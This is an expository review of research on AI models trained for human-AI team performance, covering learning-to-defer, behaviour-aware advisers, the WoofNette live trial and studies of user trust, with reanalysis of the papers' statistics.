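# Live user studies of AI models trained for team performance

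## How models are trained for a team, and what offline tests assume

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine-learning models for decisions that also involve people. For example, a model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a loan officer decides whether to lend. Developers usually train such a model as though it worked alone, adjusting it to give the right answer on as many past cases as possible. Its *standalone accuracy* is how often it is right when it decides alone, and a *standard model* is one that developers train only for standalone accuracy.

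If the loan officer ignores the model's shakier recommendations, accuracy on those cases doesn't help the bank, and the developers could have used the model's limited capacity elsewhere. Since about 2017, researchers have applied this idea in *team-trained models*, whose training or tuning objective includes the person's expected decisions. The aim is to raise *team accuracy* (how often the final decision is right when a person and a model work together) or *team utility* (the payoff of the final decision, counting the cost of errors and of human effort). Most reported gains come from calculations on stored data. Only a few studies had people work with such a model, and people may not behave as the calculations assume when they use it.

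A person and a model can split the work in two ways. An *adviser* recommends, and the person makes every final decision. For example, a loan officer reads "decline, 82% confident" and then decides whether to approve the loan. *Reliance* means following the recommendation. Under *deferral*, the model decides some cases alone and hands the rest to a person. Online shops use deferral to catch fraud. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a set-up in which a model handles most of the thousands of purchases that arrive each day, and human analysts review only the hardest ones, perhaps 5%. The share sent to analysts is the *deferral rate*, and those purchases are the *deferred set*.

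### Advisers: accept or solve

To train an AI adviser for the team, developers need a *behaviour model*, a formula or fitted model that predicts how a person will use the AI's output. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) uses one of the simplest available. For each case, the AI gives an answer and a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to that answer. The person either accepts the answer or ignores it and solves the case from scratch. A correct decision scores 1 and an error scores −β. Solving the case subtracts λ for time and effort, whether or not the person's answer is right. A person who solves the case is right with probability a, which is the same for every case.

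| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

Write p for the model's confidence, and assume that p really is the chance that the answer is right. Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p)β on average, which rearranges to (1 + β)p − β. Solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ, or (1 + β)a − β − λ. A person who wants the higher payoff accepts when the value of accepting is at least the value of solving. The lone β cancels, and dividing by 1 + β leaves the rule:

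accept when p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues set a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, so the simulated person never errs but loses half a unit of utility for each case she solves. Her threshold is 0.75. It would drop to 0.55 with a = 0.8, and rise to about 0.92 with a = 1 and β = 5.

The person ignores recommendations below the confidence threshold, so a less accurate model can lead to better team performance. As a made-up example, suppose a standard model is 95% confident, and right 95% of the time, on half the cases, and 70% confident and right 70% of the time on the other half. Its standalone accuracy is 82.5%. The person accepts its recommendations on the confident half, for a utility of 0.90 per case, and solves the rest, for 0.50 per case, so team utility is 0.70. Now suppose retraining expands the 95% group to 70% of the cases but leaves the model guessing,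 at 50% accuracy, on the remaining 30%. Standalone accuracy falls to 81.5%, but team utility rises to 0.78 because the person now solves 30% of the cases instead of 50%.

(Team accuracy actually falls here, from 97.5% to 96.5%. This person is never wrong, so each extra case she accepts can only add errors. The whole benefit is saved effort.)

A team shows *complementarity* when it outperforms both the person alone and the model alone. In the same example, a team with a utility of 0.70 does so, because the person alone scores 0.50 and the standard model alone scores 0.65. The team cannot show complementarity in accuracy, because the person is always right. Whether a team shows complementarity therefore depends on the measure. Saying that the team-trained model beat the standard model is a different claim, because it compares one team with another.

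Bansal and colleagues turned expected team utility into a training objective and tried it on two synthetic datasets and four real ones. No people took part; the accept-or-solve rule stood in for them. They scored the results in two ways. Expected utility uses the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, while realised utility (they call it "empirical") pays out the table above according to whether the recommendation was in fact right. For linear models, averaged over 50 splits of the data, retraining had these effects:

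| Dataset | Accuracy of standard model | Change in standalone accuracy | Change in expected team utility | Change in realised team utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| MIMIC hospital deaths | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
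| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |

(In the paper's running text the expected gain on Scenario1 is 0.082.)

The gains on the real datasets are small, from 0 to 0.066 with a linear model and from −0.027 to +0.049 with a small neural network, on a scale where a correct and effortless decision scores 1. Realised utility fell on all four real datasets with both kinds of model. The two measures still disagreed when Bansal and colleagues searched the linear models exhaustively on versions of the data cut down to two features, so the search procedure is not the only cause of the disagreement.

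On FICO, retraining produced a model that was uncertain about everything, so the simulated person solved every case herself, for a utility of exactly 0.5. The recidivism figures also add up to 0.5, so the expected gain on both datasets is what the team gets by switching the adviser off. But by realised utility, the standard adviser was worth keeping, with a score of 0.575 on FICO.

The expected improvement was larger when the simulated person was less reliable, reaching 0.133 on FICO and 0.127 on MIMIC at a = 0.8. On most datasets it shrank as the penalty for errors rose, because a higher threshold leaves fewer cases in which the recommendation affects the decision. Bansal and colleagues asked whether such a simple account of human behaviour would yield gains in practice, and named tests with human subjects as the next step.

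### Deferral: whose errors count

Deferral grew out of an older technique, rejection learning, in which a model may decline to answer but incurs a fixed penalty each time. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the error of whoever handles the case next, and called the result learning to defer. The paper's example is a melanoma detector that does badly on unpigmented tumours. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but the model should keep them if the doctor is even worse at them.

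Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the objective in its plainest form. For a case x with true answer y, let h(x) be the model's answer and m the person's, and let r(x) be 1 if the model defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The loss is the average over cases of

1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The left-hand term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the right-hand term counts the person's errors on the deferred set. Together they make one minus team accuracy. Developers can add a charge for each deferral, or cap the deferral rate. Without a charge or cap, the best policy is to defer a case whenever the person's chance of getting it right is at least as high as the model's. Computers cannot easily minimise this loss directly,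 so Mozannar and Sontag derived a smooth substitute with the same ideal solution, which needs only one extra output on an ordinary classifier.

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020), the third founding paper, puts more emphasis on training the parts together. Wilder and colleagues trained the predictor jointly with the policy that decides when to consult a person, optimizing for team utility with a penalty for each consultation. Their baseline trained a standard model first and added the consultation policy afterwards. The tasks were sorting galaxy images, with labels from volunteers, and finding breast cancer in lymph-node slides, with diagnoses from pathologists under time pressure. For one family of models, joint training reduced total loss on the galaxy task by an average of 39% with the simplest network and about 9% with larger ones. On the slides, the average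 reduction was 4.5% with the simplest network and almost nothing with the largest. Wilder and colleagues take this to mean that team training matters most when a model is too limited to be good at everything.

The slides also show this mechanism. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region holding 10% of the images. The jointly trained model made no errors there, compared with an error rate of 0.29 for the baseline, but it made more errors than the baseline in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The first region is small, since 10% of the 127-image dataset is about 13 images. Leitão and colleagues also point out a drawback of specialising like this, which is that a model trained to sacrifice accuracy on deferred cases can't provide useful advice to the person who receives them.

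### Offline evaluation and its assumption

Bansal, Madras, Mozannar, Wilder and their co-authors all relied on *offline evaluation*, which estimates team accuracy (or utility) from stored human answers or a simulated person. To evaluate deferral, researchers run the model on test cases that each have a known correct answer and an answer some person gave earlier. They score the model's answer on the cases it keeps and the stored human answer on the cases it defers, then average the scores.

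The stand-ins for the person vary. Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each, and drew one label at random whenever the model deferred. Wilder and colleagues used one volunteer's label per galaxy and one panel diagnosis per slide. Madras and colleagues found real decision data hard to get, so they simulated the person with a second classifier, trained on information hidden from the first, such as whether a defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. To imitate an inconsistent human, they flipped the second classifier's answers for one subgroup with 30% probability.

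This training and testing works only if the human answers do not depend on the system. Madras and colleagues explicitly treat their decision-maker as a "fixed, unknown black-box". Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, make the assumption precise by treating deferral like a medical treatment. Each case has two potential outcomes, the model's answer and the person's, and the outcome for one case must not depend on which other cases the model defers. That is often reasonable for a pill but harder to justify for a person. Someone who receives only the deferred set gets hard cases one after another, and may know that the model deferred them. The stored answers come from people who worked under neither condition, and experiments have since shown that accuracy can change under deferral.

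When the model is an adviser, offline tests assume that the person accepts its advice only when its confidence is above a threshold. If the officer in the made-up loan example instead accepts all the advice, however confident the model is, team utility is 0.65 with the standard model and 0.63 with the team-trained one, which reverses their ranking. This happens because the team's accuracy is then the model's standalone accuracy, which standard training maximises.

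In November 2026, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) wrote in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most deferral systems still assume fixed human behaviour. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their remedy adjusts deferral to the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, but they too tested it on simulated people. The radiologists' performance also changed with the time of day, which is different from people changing in response to the AI system. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) come closer to addressing that response in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*. They observe that many theoretical models treat human responses as independent of how the AI's advice is presented, and they compare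 the situation to performative prediction, where a forecast changes the thing it forecasts.

### How large a change would erase the gain

Suppose a model decides 80% of cases, getting 90% of those right, and defers the rest to a person, who gets 70% right. Team accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. If the model would get 60% of the deferred cases right, it would score 84% alone, so deferral adds 2 points. That gain disappears if the person's accuracy on the deferred cases falls from 70% to 60%.

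A fall in the person's accuracy on the deferred cases lowers team accuracy by that fall times the deferral rate, so **the break-even fall equals the gain divided by the deferral rate**. Here that is 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 points. At a deferral rate of 50%, a 2-point gain disappears after a fall of 4 points. When the comparison is with the same model deciding alone, the break-even fall also equals the person's lead over the model on the deferred cases (70% against 60%), which is, in Palomba and colleagues' terms, the average effect of deferring those cases. If receiving only hard cases makes people more careful, the offline figure is too low.

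Published offline results can have small margins by this measure. In the CIFAR10H test, Mozannar and Sontag's system scored 96.29% while deferring about 48% of the images, and the simulated crowdworker alone scored 95.22%. The system's gain over the person is 1.07 points, so it would disappear if the person's accuracy on the deferred images fell by 2.2 points. The gain is 1.2 points over their main baseline, a system that compares the model's confidence with the crowd's and also defers some images. Since both systems use people, this gain is divided by the difference between their deferral rates, about 28 points. The break-even fall is then 4.3 points, if people's accuracy falls equally under both systems. In the same dataset, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves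 of their sessions. These nine are not typical of the crowd, but their accuracy fell that much when they were working without AI.

### What counts as a live study

In a *live study*, people make decisions while working with the system. If the model is an adviser, participants see its recommendations before they make the decisions that researchers score. If the model defers, participants receive the cases it hands over. A deferral study is live even if participants aren't told that the model selected their cases, because the selection still changes the mix of cases they see.

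A test on labels from people who never saw the system is not a live user study. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on "real human responses". In one of them, a program chose between an algorithm's labels and stored labels that five crowdworkers had given to passages from biomedical journals for a 2009 dataset. The team's total reward was 237.5, compared with 235.3 for the humans alone and 231.2 for the algorithm alone. The team's lead over the humans is well within the human figure's margin of 4.2. The crowdworkers' mistakes are real, which makes this a better test than one with simulated people. But the crowdworkers could not become bored, cautious or complacent in response to a system that did not exist yet. Offline evaluation assumes that people will answer the same way once the system is running as they do on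 their own, and new labels collected without the system could not test that assumption.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier work in much the same way, into papers that simulate people, papers that recruit people only to collect annotations, and papers whose participants use the finished policy. Its own experiment with 80 participants is live because the software chose what help each person saw and revised that choice as answers came in.

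Tests on records of people who worked with a different AI system are harder to classify. Gao, Pang and colleagues use recorded interactions between radiologists and an AI, and a simulator fitted to people's past interactions with one. Unlike plain labels, such data include people's responses to advice. But the new policy did not choose what those people saw, so this is still offline evaluation.

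## Randomised comparison of a standard adviser and one trained on human confidence

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, ran the most direct live test of team training. They trained a standard adviser and a team-trained adviser on the same photographs and randomly assigned each crowdworker to one of them. Participants got 75% of the images right with the team-trained adviser and 68% with the standard one, although the team-trained adviser was less accurate on its own.

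### Weighting cases by how unsure people are

Bansal and colleagues' simulated person accepts the AI's answer if the AI's confidence is high enough. In Mahmood and colleagues' behaviour model, the decision depends on the person's confidence in her own answer. They based this model on earlier experiments in which people took an AI's advice more often when they felt unsure. If her confidence C on a case is above a threshold τ, she keeps her own answer, and otherwise she takes the AI's. C measures how sure she feels, which can differ a lot from how often she is right.

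If developers knew τ, training would be simple. The person ignores the model's answer when C is above τ, so those cases would get a training weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. The model could do very badly on the zero-weight cases without affecting the outcome.

In reality τ varies between people and over time, so Mahmood and colleagues treat it as a random draw from a known distribution. Let F(C) be the probability that τ falls below C. The person then keeps her own answer with probability F(C) and takes the model's with probability 1 − F(C), and the team's expected loss is the average over cases of

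F(C) · (loss of the person's answer) + (1 − F(C)) · (loss of the model's answer)

Training cannot change the left-hand term, because it depends only on the person's answers. Developers can therefore minimise the team's loss by minimising the right-hand term, which is ordinary training with each case weighted by 1 − F(C). If τ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(C) = C and the weight is 1 − C. An image on which people are 95% confident gets a weight of 0.05, and one on which they are 40% confident gets 0.60, twelve times as much.

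The proof holds only if F stays the same whichever model training produces. If a person sees the adviser get easy cases wrong and becomes less willing to take its advice on hard ones, her thresholds have shifted, and the weights developers computed from the old F are no longer the best.

### Simulated admissions officers

Mahmood and colleagues first tried the method on 100,000 invented college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. Test scores were more informative for a privileged group, about 75% of applicants, and grades were more informative for everyone else. The simulated admissions officers judged 90% of the privileged applicants and 60% of the others correctly, and their confidence was within 10 percentage points of their accuracy.

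Team accuracy rose most when the training weights matched the true distribution of thresholds. It usually rose even when the weights were based on the wrong distribution, except when the true thresholds clustered at the two extremes. The weight 1 − C requires no knowledge of the thresholds and did reasonably well in many cases, so the researchers used it for the live trial.

The gain was largest when the standard model and the officers were accurate on the same applicants. If they are accurate on different ones, the standard model already does well where the officers do badly, and reweighting produces nearly the same model. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from theory that an AI that supplies what people lack can raise team accuracy without becoming more accurate itself.

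In another simulation, weights based on the officers' confidence worked better than weights based on their accuracy, especially when the officers were over- or underconfident. This fits the threshold rule, under which an officer who is wrong but sure won't listen to good advice.

All these officers obeyed the threshold rule, so the simulations show that the method tolerates a bad guess about the thresholds but don't test the rule itself.

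### The live task: dogs and objects

The live trial used photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. Mahmood and colleagues picked ten classes and called the result WoofNette. Five classes are objects that most people recognise easily (church, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute). The other five are dogs that most people struggle to tell apart (Australian terrier, border terrier, dingo, Old English sheepdog and Rhodesian ridgeback).

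The researchers estimated human confidence in a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the pilot, 206 workers each classified 18 images without AI help. The images came from a pool of 500, and the pilot produced 4,644 labels, about nine per image. (These counts are inconsistent, since 206 workers classifying 18 images each would produce 3,708 labels.) The researchers used agreement between workers as a stand-in for confidence. If eight out of nine workers call a picture a golf ball, C is 0.89. Workers can agree on a wrong answer, so a high C doesn't guarantee accuracy. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict C from the image, which gave them a weight for each of the 9,446 training images.

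Both advisers were copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. A fully trained ResNet-50 is extremely accurate on these classes, so people can add little. Mahmood and colleagues therefore stopped training once a model reached 65% accuracy, close to the workers' own. On the full test set, the standard model scored 69% and the team-trained model 65%. On the 300 test images used in the trial, they scored 73% and 67%.

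Because the adviser's training was stopped early, the trial is more a test of the mechanism than of a product. Anyone who needed these pictures labelled would train the model fully and use it without human help.

Participants were US workers on the same marketplace. After a tutorial and a practice image, each classified 18 images with help from one adviser. They earned $1.20, plus 5 cents per correct answer if they got more than 70% right. After excluding people who failed either of two attention checks, Mahmood and colleagues had 130 participants and 2,340 decisions.

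| Images | Decisions | People alone (pilot) | Standard model alone | Team-trained model alone | Team with standard model | Team with team-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1,144 | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 1,196 | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All | 2,340 | 66% | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

Teams with the team-trained adviser show complementarity because they scored 75%, higher than people alone (66%) or that model alone (67%). Teams with the standard adviser do not, because they scored lower than the 73% the standard model would have scored alone. The team-trained adviser's teams beat the standard adviser's teams by 7 points, but they beat the standard model alone by only 2. The figure for people alone is less reliable than the others because it comes from different workers looking at different images.

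### Where the gain came from

Weighting each row by its share of the decisions gives a total gain of 6.6 points. Dogs contribute 4.6 points (9 points on 51% of decisions) and objects about 2 (4 points on 49%).

The threshold rule predicts the dog result. People are unsure about dogs, so they listen, and the team-trained model gives them better advice. The object result is odd because people with the team-trained model beat the other group, even though that model was 23 points worse than the standard one on objects. If they had ignored it completely, they should only have matched the other group.

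If people take good and bad advice on objects equally often, each team's accuracy should lie between the person's and the model's. Teams with the standard adviser scored 82% with an 86% model, so people alone would have to score 82% or less. The other teams scored 86% with a 63% model, so people alone would have to score 86% or more. No accuracy for people alone makes both scores fit the rule.

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that some object images are hard too, and that the team-trained model helped with those. To check, they split all 300 images at the median of predicted confidence. On the more confident half, the team-trained model scored 21 points lower than the standard model (64% against 85%), but its teams scored 4 points higher (85% against 81%). So the unexplained gain remains on images where people should need no help. The split isn't much of a new test, though, because its halves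 seem to contain largely the same images as the object and dog sets. The standard model scored 85% and 61% on the two halves, and 86% and 61% on objects and dogs.

The result could have other explanations. An adviser that makes mistakes like calling a golf ball a parachute may prompt people to look more carefully at every picture. Or the standard adviser may have made people less accurate, since Kong and colleagues show that someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent counts it twice and can do worse than she would alone. The result could also be due to chance. Mahmood and colleagues report no answers from before participants saw the advice, so the trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

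### What the significance test counted

Mahmood and colleagues report a t-test (a comparison of two averages) for the overall gain, with p < 0.001. They describe it as comparing "subjects in the two treatments" but don't say whether each data point was a person or a single decision. This matters because one person's 18 decisions are not independent; carelessness, for example, would lower a worker's score on all of them.

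The paper's results table also puts three stars, meaning p < 0.001, beside the gap between the two models' own accuracies (73% and 67%). With the 300 images as data points, a gap that size gives a p of about 0.005 at best. It reaches p < 0.001 only if the test counts each image once for every participant who saw it, so the stars in the table probably come from tests that treat each decision as a separate data point.

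If the 2,340 decisions were independent and split evenly between the groups, the gain of 6.6 points would have a standard error of 1.9 points and a p of about 0.0004, in line with the reported result. If the analysis instead uses one average per person, the result depends on how much workers differ in skill. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is about 2.6 points, p is about 0.01, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.5 to 11.7 points. There is probably still an overall gain, but its size is quite uncertain.

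The 4-point gain for objects has three stars in the table but is described as insignificant in the text. The text is almost certainly right. Even if the decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 2.2 points and p about 0.07, and three stars would require a gain of about 7 points. The same applies to the 4-point gain on the more confident half of the images. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the odd part of the result, in which case the true gain would be nearer 4.6 points than 6.6.

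The live results depend on one trained copy of each adviser. A copy from another training run would make different mistakes, and none of these figures include this further source of chance variation.

### An adviser that errs where people feel sure

Two years later, the same Purdue University group challenged the idea that people's willingness to listen to a model stays fixed. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue that a complementary model loses people's trust by making mistakes on cases where they feel sure, and that they then ignore it on cases where they need it.

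Their reliance formula keeps the threshold and adds trust. On cases where the person is confident, she keeps her own answer, as before. On the rest she takes the model's answer only with probability r, where

r = the share of her confident cases on which the model agrees with her

When a person is unsure, her expected accuracy is r · (model's accuracy on those cases) + (1 − r) · (her own accuracy on them), where r is the probability that she follows the model. The formula favours agreement with her confident answers even when they are wrong, because she trusts the model more when it repeats her mistakes and less when it corrects them.

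Developers now have two goals. They want the model to be right where people are unsure (complementing them) and to agree with people where they are sure. Amin and colleagues prove that these goals can conflict. Take any model and adjust its parameters slightly in the direction that improves agreement fastest. The price is the increase in loss on unsure cases per unit of disagreement removed, and it is at least

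(λ/κ) · (d_c/d_a) · (−cos φ)

Here d_a and d_c are the distances from the model's parameters to those of the best agreeing model and the best complementing model. φ is the angle between the directions in which the two losses rise fastest, so −cos φ is positive when a step that helps one goal hurts the other. The ratio λ compares how sharply the two losses curve, and κ = 2α − 1, where α is people's accuracy on the cases they feel sure about. As the model approaches the best agreeing model, d_a shrinks to zero and the trade-off grows without limit, provided that a step that helps one goal still hurts the other.

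The proof covers logistic regression, a simple linear method, on questions with two possible answers. It does not apply if one model can do both jobs. On WoofNette, a network trained for long enough mostly could, because people are right about 86% of the objects and a model that is also right will usually agree with them. Most of the conflict in this task seems to come from stopping the training early. This fits Wilder and colleagues' finding that team training helps most when a model is too limited to be good at everything. Even with a perfect model, some conflict would remain on images where people are sure but wrong.

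Amin and colleagues propose two models. One learns to reproduce people's answers, with the most weight on cases where people are confident. The other learns the correct answers, with the most weight on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident, so it doesn't need to know how confident the person is. The researchers prove that, with perfect routing, the pair's loss is lower than the best single model's by at least κμp(1 − p)D²/2, where p is the share of confident cases, D is the distance between the two models' parameters and μ is a lower bound on how sharply the losses curve. The guaranteed improvement is therefore largest when confident and unsure cases are about equally common and call for very different models.

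Kong and colleagues treat trust as something to adjust in the user, separately from the model, so building trust doesn't have to involve a model that echoes the user. In their data, 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with one of two chatbots and gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The researchers estimate that correcting this would raise accuracy by about 2.6 points with the stronger chatbot and almost nothing with the weaker one.

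### The same images with simulated people

Amin and colleagues tested their system on WoofNette but used simulated people. They drew each person's answers from the pattern of errors in the 2024 pilot, gave that person a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8, and applied the reliance formula. The simulated people scored 65.1% alone.

| Adviser | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
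| Agreeing model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementing model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained on the reliance formula | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, chosen by the person's true confidence | 80.4% | 74.8% |
| Two models, chosen by the models' own confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Agreement alone does harm. People trust the agreeing model and then follow it into errors on dogs, and they end up 4 points worse than with no adviser. The two-model system does best, with a lead of 6.0 points over the standard adviser and 4.2 over the single team-trained model. (Amin and colleagues give these as "up to 9%" and 6%, which are relative increases.)

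The two-model system scores 82.6% when it decides alone, so adding the person lowers the score by 7.5 points. It is also a better adviser than the standard model by 12.7 points, and the comparison does not separate this advantage from any benefit from trust. Early stopping may explain part of the advantage. Training stopped when each network reached around 65% over all the images, but a specialist can reach 65% by doing very well on half of them and poorly on the rest. The system then mostly uses each specialist on the half it handles well. A fairer comparison would use a single standard model trained until it reaches 82.6%.

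The complementing model is the row most comparable to the live trial, because its training weights follow the same idea as those used in 2024. It beats the standard adviser by 0.8 points with simulated people who lose trust, compared with a gain of 6.6 points with real people in the live trial. Training on the full reliance formula raises the simulated gain only to 1.8 points. The standard adviser's teams scored about the same in both tests (69.1% simulated, 68% live), so almost all of the difference between the simulated and live gains comes from how people did with the team-trained model.

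The live figures also allow a rough check of the formula. If objects are treated as the confident cases and dogs as the unsure ones, and people's and models' errors on objects are unrelated, participants would agree with the standard model on about 74% of objects (0.86 × 0.86) and with the team-trained one on about 54% (0.86 × 0.63). Under the formula, they would take the advice on the same shares of dog images, and switching from the standard adviser to the team-trained one would raise dog accuracy by about 2.5 points, but it rose by 9. Working backwards from the dog scores gives reliance of about 60% with the standard adviser and 72% with the team-trained one, whereas the formula implies more reliance on the standard adviser.

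This check can't rule the formula out. The gain on dogs has a margin of error of at least 5.5 points either way, so 2.5 is only just outside the plausible range. The figures for people working alone also come from different images. Still, the trial shows no sign that the team-trained model's blunders on objects made people ignore its advice on dogs.

### Whether 18 images are enough to lose trust

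The effect behind the formula appears in live data. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to meet again. The first 20 cases were ones people usually feel sure about, and the last 10 were ones they usually feel unsure about. Each participant worked with one of three models. All three were correct on 70% of the first 20 cases, but they were designed to agree with most people on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. Nobody learned how accurate their model was. On the last 10 cases, the three models gave identical advice, and people followed it less if their model had disagreed with them earlier. Final answers matched the model's less often with the 40% model than with the 100% model, by 0.34 standard deviations. People who first disagreed with the model also switched to its answer less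 often, by 0.49 standard deviations.

That is a modest effect, and it came from much more disagreement than WoofNette participants saw. In Lu and Yin's study, the model matched people's own first answers 45% of the time in one group and 90% in another, a gap of about 45 points, over 20 consecutive cases where people were confident. In the WoofNette trial the gap was about 20 points by the estimate above, and each participant saw only about nine objects, mixed in with the dogs. On average, the standard adviser got about one of those nine wrong and the team-trained adviser about three, so a typical participant with the team-trained adviser had seen one or two of these mistakes by the halfway point.

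Other experiments disagree about how much a few errors matter. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) found that as few as five predictions with badly misjudged confidence, especially confident wrong ones, lowered trust over many later interactions. Most WoofNette participants met fewer than five on objects, but a worker who used the adviser for an hour would quickly meet more. People may also generalise too broadly. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after evidence that they aren't. Someone with this expectation would doubt the adviser on terriers after seeing it misname a gas pump.

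Errors on easy cases may not be especially damaging, though. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 participants watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones, and then bid for the chance to use it. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, which was not significant, although they did lower people's expectations of AI's performance more. Earlier work cited in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) did find that people distrusted detectors that failed on images that looked easy. If the number of errors matters more than how easy the cases are, the team-trained adviser should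 be at little disadvantage, since it made only about one more error per participant than the standard one (six against five).

Feedback could also change how much users rely on a team-trained model. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases. Earlier agreement then no longer had a clear effect on reliance, and participants mostly went by the accuracy figure. Such feedback would remove the penalty in Amin and colleagues' formula but create a different one, because a team-trained model has lower overall accuracy. Users who learn that their adviser is right 67% of the time, when they could have had one at 73%, may rely on it less even on dogs, where it is the better of the two.

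Eighteen images are probably too few to show whether trust erodes. In the trial, the gain appeared before people knew the adviser well. Comparing the gain on dogs in the first nine images with the gain in the last nine could reveal erosion, but Mahmood and colleagues don't report results by position. With about 300 dog decisions per group in each half, only a large decline would be visible. A proper test would keep the same people working with the same adviser for several hundred images.

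## Experiments that tune an adviser's errors or stated confidence to its users

When Mahmood and colleagues retrained their adviser, its overall accuracy and its pattern of errors changed together. Other researchers have changed one property at a time and measured how real users responded. The researchers chose the change by optimising a behaviour model in only one of these live tests, which was on stated confidence. In the others they set the adviser's errors or confidence by hand, so the results show whether a property matters to people but not whether team training can produce it.

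### Missed cases and false alarms

A detection model can miss its target or raise a false alarm. Developers can usually trade one error for the other by changing how confident the model must be before it raises the alarm. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this trade on 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. All 58 had played before, but their skill varied widely.

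Each participant judged 20 practice videos and then 40 more without help. They then judged 40 with an AI assistant, seeing the correct answer after each, and a final 40 with the assistant but no feedback. This adds up to 140 videos, although the paper's abstract gives 150. The main comparison is between the two sets of 40 without feedback.

The assistant was a simulation that was right on exactly 75% of the videos. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three versions, which differed in their *true positive rate* (the share of stalled vessels the assistant got right) and *true negative rate* (the share of flowing vessels it got right).

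| Assistant | True positive rate | True negative rate | All players: alone → with assistant | Mid-level players: alone → with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 66% → 72% | 66% → 70% |
| Few false alarms | 55% | 95% | 66% → 72% | 68% → 72% |
| Few missed stalls | 95% | 55% | 68% → 77% | 70% → 80% |

Players improved with the assistant, and the differences between versions were not significant. With about 20 players per version, the test had only a 15% chance of detecting differences as small as the ones observed.

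The tuning seemed to matter for the 33 mid-level players, who scored about 68% alone. Six of the eight who had the assistant that rarely missed stalls ended above the assistant's own 75%, compared with 7 of the 25 who had other versions. The 16 weakest players scored 51% alone, which is close to guessing, and 67% with help, with no clear difference between versions. The nine strongest scored 88% with or without help.

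The likely reason is that players were already good at recognising flowing vessels (75% right) and poor at recognising stalled ones (57%). An assistant that rarely misses stalls helps where they are weak, and it typically errs by calling a flowing vessel stalled, a mistake they can often catch. Players followed about a third of this version's wrong recommendations, compared with about half for the version with few false alarms. Their accuracy on flowing vessels rose from 77% to 81%, although the assistant got only 55% of those right.

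Players benefited without knowing the assistant's weaknesses. Most thought it made equal numbers of errors on the two kinds of vessel, whichever version they had. Their most commonly reported strategy was to consult the assistant when unsure, which is close to the threshold rule Mahmood and colleagues assumed.

The evidence for the mid-level group is thin. It comes from only eight people, and the reported significance test (p = 0.043) averages each player's scores with and without the assistant. The test therefore includes the lead of 2 to 4 points that these players had before they saw any advice.

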